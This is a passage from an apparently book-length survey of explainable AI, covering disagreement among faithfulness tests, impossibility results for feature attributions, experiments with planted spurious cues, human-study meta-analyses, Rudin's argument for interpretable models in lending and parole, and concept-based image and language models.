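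Accuracy is hard to define. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the stated reasons and checks whether the model's output changes. Another keeps only the stated reasons and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose the toy lender's notice gives high debt as the only reason. It passes the first test, because the applicant would have got the loan without the debt. It fails the second, because someone with a steady income and high debt but no missed payment scores 70 and gets the loan. Shanklin and colleagues also examine a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons using a version of SHAP. They find that the context of a refusal notice justifies some of the proposal's choices but doesn't settle others.

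An accurate reason for a refusal can still hide unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant whose notice truthfully cites a short rental history would not learn from it whether that record was a proxy for something the lender is not allowed to consider.

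Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, Colorado banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. If a bank had wrongly recorded a payment as missed, the applicant could then find the error without relying on the bank to choose a counterfactual that reveals it.

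## Planted flaws and impossibility proofs: can the explanations be relied on?

Laws that require accurate reasons for a refusal assume that someone can check those reasons against the model. The obvious way for an auditor to check is to query the model, but some questions can't be answered by any number of queries.

### What queries cannot settle

TREPAN's rule for the toy lender, which requires at least two of steady income, no high debt and no missed payment, gives the same decisions as the score on all eight inputs. An auditor who sees only decisions therefore can't find out whether the lender uses the rule or the score. Seeing the scores would help, because two applicants who each meet exactly two conditions can score 60 and 70. But the auditor still couldn't distinguish the formula from a stored table of the eight scores, because the two would match on every query.

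This matters to the refused applicant only if the lender later moves the pass mark, since both procedures respond the same way to any change in the application.

Larger models are also harder to check because they have too many possible inputs to test. Thirty yes-or-no features have about 1.07 billion combinations. If the model makes an exception for just one of them, a million random queries have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

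To draw conclusions about the other 99.9 per cent, an auditor must assume something about the model. If every feature adds a fixed amount to the score, the auditor can work out the whole model from 31 queries, one with every feature off and 30 with a single feature on. If pairs of features can also interact, as debt and missed payments do in the loan formula, the auditor needs 435 more queries, one for each pair. Further queries can show that such an assumption is false, but the auditor would have to test every input to confirm it.

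For numerical features, the useful assumption is smoothness. A model is L-Lipschitz if changing an input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used this property to calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Their test tries n random values of the feature within a range of width δ. It never raises a false alarm, and if the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, then

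chance of detecting it = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

A smooth model can't jump by ε at one value and immediately back, so any such change affects a range of values, and random queries have a fair chance of landing in that range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the change 92 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

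### A theorem about attributions

People often read feature attributions as predictions about changes. On this reading, a positive number for income means that more income would help, and a zero means that income makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither conclusion is safe under four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline.
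- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- **A flexible family of models:** the model could be any function made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can represent.
- **A wide baseline:** the feature can vary around the case's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.

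SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the case.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution, the theorem gives

success rate on rising models + success rate on falling models ≤ 1

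Each rate is the worst case over all models of that kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each rate, which adds up to 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

The proof's idea can be illustrated with one feature. An applicant earning £30,000 scores 50, and the baseline applicants score 40 on average, so completeness fixes the attribution for income at +10. Around £30,000, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in another. We can still make the baseline average 40 in both models by adjusting the scores of applicants far from £30,000, so income's attribution is +10 in both. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features, because the adjustment can be confined to one feature's own function. It also works for any attribution, including zero, and for any behaviour near the applicant.

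The theorem doesn't apply to the toy lender, because a yes-or-no feature has no nearby values. The proof also shows only that problematic models exist, so a trained network might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to assume this. The first is a calculation for a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a suitable range of baselines, the attribution and the model's slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

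One experiment tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. The methods were used to judge whether raising each feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing on almost every data set. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because those models were simple, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

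This makes SHAP values unsuitable for questions about changes, though not wrong, and researchers do use them for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment.

They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it, and their own experiment supports this. To find the right answer about raising or lowering a feature, they ran the model on 20 copies of the case with that feature shifted up or down, which makes 200 queries for ten features. Their SHAP settings, 500 subsets with 100 background cases each, allowed up to 50,000 queries.

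### Flaws planted on purpose

Direct queries work when the user knows what to ask. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case of a model with a flaw that nobody suspects. Their example is an engineer checking a model that appears to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but instead responds to a hospital's tag in the image.

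They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, so that the model could learn the cue instead of the subject. To confirm that it had, they added the cue to other images and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model flawed if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

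None of the explanation methods they tested works from outputs alone:

- Four attribution methods (input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) use gradients to make a map of the important pixels.
- TCAV uses the network's internal activations to measure its reliance on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes.
- Influence functions need the training data and the model's parameters to rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

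The results therefore apply to LIME and KernelSHAP only by analogy. But the methods tested had more information than an outsider could get, so restricted access can't explain their failures.

For the attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using a similarity score. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 count as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

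| Maps compared | Three other methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound models on images without a tag | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the flawed model used it. But they also highlighted it to a fair degree when the sound model ignored it, so a user could easily mistake the sound model for a flawed one. Guided Backprop was best at showing a known tag, but on ordinary images its maps for the two models looked much the same.

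The other three methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. That seems fair for most users, who have one model and no sound copy to compare it with, and would have to guess what a difference meant. The blurred background was hard for every attribution method to detect, and TCAV missed it even when the researchers tested for it specifically. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of whether explainers can detect unknown cues, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them.

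Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the flawed model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Among people who saw explanations but had not heard about possible false cues, the median was 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation tested. It fell to 2 only among people who knew about the cues and used TCAV.

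The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Some of that caution was indiscriminate, since influence functions also lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3 among people who didn't know about the cues. The results fit with LIME's wolf-and-husky test, where the snow was clearly visible.

An explanation can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can also add it to some images, as the researchers did, and see whether the model's answers change. The researchers planted these flaws and wanted people to find them, but a model's owner can make such explanations misleading.

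### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Explanations can also conflict when nobody has planted a flaw. For the refused loan applicant, LIME's narrowest fit gave high debt an effect of −30, while SHAP gave it −20 or −12.5, depending on the baseline. Testing which explanation is most faithful may not settle the matter, because the tests can also give conflicting results, as they did for the toy lender's refusal notice.

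Shanklin and colleagues give a fuller example, a model with four yes-or-no features, here called A to D. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points respectively. They compare three explanations of the score of 20, each of which ranks a different pair of features highest:

| Top two features | Error in predicting single removals | Score with only the top two | Points lost without the top two |
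|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 1 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | **7** | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 6 | **19** |

The error is an average squared error, so lower is better. In the other two columns, higher is better. Each explanation does best on one test, and the calculations are all correct. The features interact, so the effect of removing one is a poor guide to the effect of removing two.

Shanklin and colleagues reject the search for the most accurate test, because it assumes that all the tests measure the same thing. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in which altered inputs they use, what response they count in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. These choices define different quantities, so better measurement would not make the tests agree.

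The underlying difficulty is that a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it. We can't say whether the list is true until we choose between these meanings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should be based on the purpose of the explanation.

They apply this to a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given for a credit refusal. The method compares the applicant with an approved profile and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with two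 reasons would list late payments and inquiries.

Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would remove all 4 points. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. I think this is a strong objection when the purpose is to help people find errors. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also miss factors that matter. As in the "1 OR 1" example, if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so both appear harmless.

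Any test an auditor chooses measures only the explanation. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to identify alleged human rights violations in court judgments, with and without an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty left accuracy and differences between demographic groups essentially unchanged, but in all five training runs it made the SHAP explanations worse at picking out words sufficient for the prediction. A meaningless version of the penalty, made by shuffling the word pairs, had the same effect. An auditor would have been wrong to infer from the change in the explanations that fairness had changed.

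### Do explanations help people?

An explanation could fail some of these tests and still be useful. One way to check is to test whether it helps people predict the model's outputs. In the usual procedure, which *ConSim* (2025) describes, participants learn about the task, see examples of the model's predictions with or without explanations, and then predict its outputs for new cases. The share they get right measures how well they understand the model's behaviour.

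People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so these studies need to compare predictions made with and without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether the same users' predictions improve after they see explanations. Human studies are hard to run at scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict outputs without using the explanations, in which case a high score is weak evidence of what a person would learn from them.

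Most users care more about making good decisions with a model's help than about predicting its outputs. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people did classification tasks, such as judging whether a review was genuine. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Effect on performance | Interval |
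|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.52 would put the average person with explained advice ahead of about 70 per cent of people with no help. An effect of 0.09 would put them ahead of only about 54 per cent of people given the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The better studies found even less benefit from explanations, and the average effect of explanations was no longer statistically significant without the high-risk studies.

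Choosing a different kind of explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies on image heat maps, also found that the AI's accuracy mattered a great deal and the details of the explanation surprisingly little. These findings are another reason to doubt that the explanations caused the improvement in the surgery study.

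Explanations help with some tasks more than the average suggests. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments in which people judged text. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect fake hotel reviews, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a product review was positive. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgements had missed. Designers could check for this by running a pilot without explanations and seeing where people go wrong.

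To benefit from explanations, people may also need to find out whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each human–AI team with whichever partner did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and correct answers, teams did better by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

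A lack of feedback is a plausible reason why explanations disappoint, since people can't learn when to trust them without finding out how their decisions turned out. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave that feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Feedback is also hard to give in lending and medicine, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear, or never appear if the lender refuses the loan.

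### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a model to predict a phenomenon, then use explanations of which features the model relies on to try to learn how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness involves comparing the model's workings with those of the phenomenon.

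In the easiest to detect of three cases, researchers trained networks to recognise a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The infected and healthy patients' images came from different sources, so the networks could use the markers to predict infection. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had shown the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs, and telling them apart took medical knowledge.

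Suppose a false cue predicts the disease at every hospital. For example, sick patients might always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A model that relies on position and a model that relies on signs of the disease would then make identical predictions on every available image, so testing at more hospitals would not tell them apart. The lender's four-row record had the same problem. To distinguish the models, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in the same position as healthy patients. They would have to obtain it by altering an existing image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way, and either would require some knowledge of the disease.

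The last case has no false cues. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works the way the phenomenon does. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the wrong model would have the same evidence as a scientist with the right one. The loan score and the two-out-of-three rule are a small example.

This last case proves less than the others. If a model gave the right answer for every input, including inputs an experimenter had deliberately changed, a scientist could use it to predict the effect of any such change. The mechanism would still be unknown, but that might not matter much for choosing a treatment. Real models are nowhere near this accurate, so the case of the patients' positions is the more important warning.

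Researchers could try to get around this argument by building causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only use the right kind of structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model might describe the phenomenon. But the researchers would have supplied that structure themselves, so the explanation would not be evidence for it. An explanation can offer only a hypothesis. If a model predicts a disease from an unexpected region of an image, that region is worth investigating, but only an experiment or independent biological evidence can show whether it has anything to do with the disease.

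## The proposal to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin proposes that developers use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions such as parole, lending and medical diagnosis, instead of training a black box and then building an explainer for it. This would avoid unreliable explanations, because interpretable models don't need them. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. An interpretable model for a table of meaningful features is usually short, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

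### Why a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. She says such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box on every input could replace it. For example, TREPAN's two-out-of-three rule gives all eight of the toy lender's decisions correctly, so the lender could use the rule and drop the score.

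A surrogate that doesn't match the black box exactly is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and someone who can't tell which tenth has no reason to trust any of them. Even a surrogate that makes the same predictions may use different features. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions, and defendants would wrongly believe that the model had flagged them for being black.

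Some explanations give too little detail to be useful, even if they are correct. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, because a heat map shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them.

There are practical problems too. Engineers have two models to check instead of one. Judges have to combine a COMPAS score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and may not know that it omits them. Complicated forms also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 or more COMPAS answers, more than half of all forms will contain an error. But the violent score uses at most 26 inputs, so at most about 23 per cent of forms would contain an error that could affect it.

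### Narrower questions and known disagreements

The argument that a perfect explanation could replace the model applies only to explanations that cover every input. "Without the debt, the score would have been 70" is exactly true of the toy lender, but it can't be used to score other applicants. The anchor "refuse anyone with high debt and a missed payment" is also never wrong, but it makes no prediction for six of the eight kinds of applicant. Whether such explanations leave out too much depends on what the applicant wants to know.

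The 90 per cent argument depends on users being unable to tell where the surrogate fails. As with TREPAN's tree, anyone who can query the black box can run both models and discard the explanation where their outputs differ. If the toy lender's surrogate were the rule "grant a loan to anyone with a steady income", the refused applicant would get no explanation. That is better than a false explanation, but it doesn't satisfy a legal duty to explain.

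Even when the rule matches the lender's decision, it may do so for a different reason. An applicant with no steady income, high debt and a missed payment scores 20, and both the lender and the rule refuse. The explanation would be the lack of a steady income, but a steady income would raise the score only to 40, and the lender would still refuse. Knowing which 90 per cent of cases agree therefore doesn't solve this problem, which Rudin considers the more important one.

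Explaining a black box adds a second model to check, but the second sometimes exposes faults in the first. Rudin accepts this in the case of a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine. She writes that the problem would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. The tests with planted flaws give less support to explainers, since most people who saw explanations didn't reject the flawed model when nobody had warned them about the flaw.

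### Three rules against COMPAS

The proposal would have a serious drawback if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. A well-known graph of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

The best-known example against the trade-off is a model for predicting re-arrest within two years, which uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences:

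1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced these rules from the Broward County data by minimising

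share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add rules one at a time and may produce lists with far more rules than necessary. CORELS finds the best list, using theorems to rule out most possible lists without testing them. It took less than a minute on these data.

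Three rules would also reproduce the toy lender's decisions: refuse anyone with both high debt and a missed payment; otherwise grant a loan to anyone with a steady income; otherwise grant a loan to anyone with neither problem, and refuse the rest. With λ at 0.01, this list has a loss of 0.03, while the single rule about steady income has a loss of 0.26 because it gets two rows wrong. With λ at 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.45, so CORELS would choose the single rule. The lender would then follow that rule and give the refused applicant the loan. Simplifying an interpretable model can make its decisions worse, but the explanation stays true because the simplified model is the one making the decisions.

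On the Broward County data, the CORELS model and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good evidence that the county gained no accuracy from using a secret formula. It is weaker evidence that complex models add no accuracy, because COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Rudin's more relevant evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones are about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. The data may contain little that would help any of these models predict it, since about four in ten of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk were not arrested again.

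Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and processing the data again. Its most accurate models were short and used meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

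Rudin suggests why this might happen often. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate. The larger this group, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular task.

### A proposed rule for high-stakes uses

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Courts and customers could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

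The obstacles are partly commercial. A company can't charge for each prediction if its model is three rules that anyone can copy, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Interpretable models also take more expert time and are harder to compute, and many organisations lack the staff to build them. The ban could discourage companies from working on useful problems if it were applied too widely.

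Enforcement would also be difficult. If interpretability has no general definition, a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a model with 40 terms qualifies. A company that prefers its black box also has little reason to try hard to build an interpretable rival. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep companies honest, but a regulator could do better by letting outsiders build competing models with the same data.

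### Replies from defenders of explainers

Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that a separate explainer leaves engineers free to use whatever model works best. More recent defenders concede more to Rudin. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people also rely on human experts whose explanations don't match their actual reasoning.

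As evidence, Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when heat maps accompanied the AI's predictions. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but Haag's review of 33 experiments found a much smaller average benefit. The X-ray experiment also compares a black box with an explanation to one without, whereas Rudin wants to replace the black box.

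*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of post-hoc explanations in science. Scientists often want to understand a natural phenomenon more than the model, and a rough explanation can suggest a hypothesis for them to test. Oh concedes that computer scientists have proved it intractable, for most non-trivial models, to produce explanations that are both readable and strictly faithful. Oh considers rough explanations acceptable if researchers check them against evidence and state their limits. The defence covers only models that researchers can access, so it offers little to a borrower scored by a secret model.

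The lender that writes the explanation may also not want borrowers to challenge it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that providers have many undetectable ways to choose the local explanation that suits them. The toy lender could report the effect of the refused applicant's high debt as −30, −20 or −12.5 and defend any of these figures. Outsiders can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly.

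Rudin's case is therefore strongest where the data are structured and the two sides have opposing interests. Lending meets both conditions.

### Images: predicting through named concepts

Interpretable models are harder to build for images than for structured data. Rudin gives one example for images, a network that compares parts of a photo with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in those images. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but whether they count as similar depends on a measure the network learned.

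Concept bottleneck models take another route. They first predict concepts that people can name, such as "yellow legs", and then predict the answer from those concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from a black box that is already trained:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the black box's internal activity into separate patterns.
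2. A language model looks at ten images that strongly activate each pattern and ten that don't, and gives the pattern a name.
3. The language model marks whether the concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new layer learns to predict the concepts from the black box's internal activity, and a simple weighted sum turns them into a class.

De Santis and colleagues limited the weighted sum so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class. They also tried looser limits of up to 30 concepts.

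| Task | Black box | Five concepts | Average over limits of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

The concept models performed better than earlier ones of the same type but worse than the black box in every comparison. On skin lesions, the five-concept version made about a third more mistakes than the black box, a serious drawback in medicine. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that a trade-off remains and that black boxes still perform better.

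The extra step makes some mistakes easier to trace. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't in the image. A dermatologist could have caught that error, and setting the concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

The model doesn't show why it detected the nests, because only the final sum is readable and the network that predicts the concepts is still a black box. The names can also be misleading, because a concept's exact value may carry other information. A lender's concept of "financial strain", for example, could also encode an applicant's neighbourhood. De Santis and colleagues tested for this leakage by replacing the concept names with random words before labelling the images. With ten or more concepts per prediction, the bird model was about as accurate with random words as with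 real concepts. With three to five, it was more accurate with real concepts, but still well above chance with random words.

### Language: explanation as part of training

Text is even harder, because a short list of rules can't write a paragraph. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that Rudin's choice is no longer available in many fields that use language models, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of replacement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to produce text and the material for explaining it at the same time.

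They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm, and used another model to label about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Steerling learned both to fill in missing tokens and to recognise the labelled concepts. Just before it chooses a token, its internal state passes through a concept module that splits the state into three parts:

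score of a token = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Known concepts come from the library, and Steerling learned about three times as many unknown ones without labels. The residual is whatever neither group captures. The sum is exact, so anyone with the model can calculate how much each concept added to a token's score. After further training, each token uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts.

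Training on missing tokens also helps with a problem in SHAP and LIME, which have to query a model on inputs unlike its training data. Steerling's training included blanks throughout, so replacing a word with a blank is a fair way to measure what the word contributed.

The next table compares Steerling with other small open models. The average covers seven tests.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average |
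|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10 per cent of the other models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is impressive for a first attempt at this scale, but Steerling trails the best of them by almost 16 points. The table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training.

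Tests that compared smaller models with and without the concept module give better evidence. Adding the module did not appear to reduce performance more as models grew. This trend probably looks better than it is, because the fixed library took up a large share of the smallest models and held them back. Removing the residual would have made every prediction depend only on the concepts, but performance dropped so much without it that Madsen and colleagues kept it.

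Much of Steerling remains unexplained. The concept module accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to its predictions, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no names from the library. The names of the known concepts have been only partly tested. Eight people rated names for 34 of them, giving the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The module holds about 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Most of the rest determine which concepts are active, and these are as hard to follow as the parameters of any other language model. Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but the resemblance doesn't show that those texts caused the output. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

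### Faithful but arbitrary

Madsen and colleagues also argue that a perfectly faithful post hoc explanation can be arbitrary. Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but work differently, so the reason someone receives may depend on which model the developer kept. On the toy lender's four-row record, for example, one run might produce a model that uses the debt rule and another a model that uses the missed-payment rule, and their faithful explanations would contradict each other.

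The explanation can still be correct, because an applicant wants to know what the model that refused the loan relied on, and a faithful explanation should change if the model changes. But the argument does show that the decision procedure was partly a matter of chance, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues propose comparing several equally good models. Interpretable models have the same problem, because the Rashomon set in which Rudin hopes to find a simple model may contain several, each with different reasons for its decisions.

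Steerling's remedy is to keep the terms of the explanation the same in every training run: the concept library, the meaning of a blank and the way contributions add up. Two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

### A language model reads, a readable model decides

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (June 2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would make the decision instead of the language model. Experts would build the network in advance from the relevant law. The language model would remain opaque, but it would only extract facts from documents and put the result into words.

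In the paper's example, someone applies for a state benefit. The language model processes the file and classifies the applicant as unemployed with high confidence, but also detects weak signs of regular income. The network detects the conflict and has the language model check the evidence on income again. The second check finds no evidence of regular income, and the network calculates a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible. The applicant can see each step and could dispute, for example, the record of 18 months' contributions.

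Many decisions based on documents come down to applying a rule to a few facts. Only extracting those facts requires a language model, and an interpretable model can then make the decision. Rudin's choice between explaining a black box and using an interpretable model may therefore be less strict than the paper suggests.

The language model can still misread a letter. The network can catch the mistake if it conflicts with other facts, but if it fits everything else, the network will reason correctly from a false fact. Language models' confidence scores also aren't the kind of probability that a Bayesian network needs, and nobody has worked out a sound way to convert them. The framework is still only a design, and someone would have to decide who builds the network and who may change it. The paper warns that a badly built network could be more dangerous than an opaque model, because officials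 may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with a tidy record of its reasoning.

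## Language models that can only be reached by queries

The toy lender's model returns a number, so an explainer can immediately detect that clearing the debt raises the refused applicant's score from 40 to 70. A language model returns text, and the companies that sell access to the strongest models give outsiders little else, which makes perturbation harder in several ways.

A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an explainer deletes a sentence and gets a new answer, a single try isn't enough to tell whether the deletion or chance caused the change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs each prompt 500 times and explains the most frequent answer. That works for short answers from small open models, but a long reply may never come up twice.

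There may also be no score to track, because the difference between two versions of a generated letter has no obvious unit. Prompts can run to many pages, and companies charge by the amount of text, so anyone using a method that needs a thousand queries pays for the whole prompt a thousand times.

### Changing a prompt one sentence at a time

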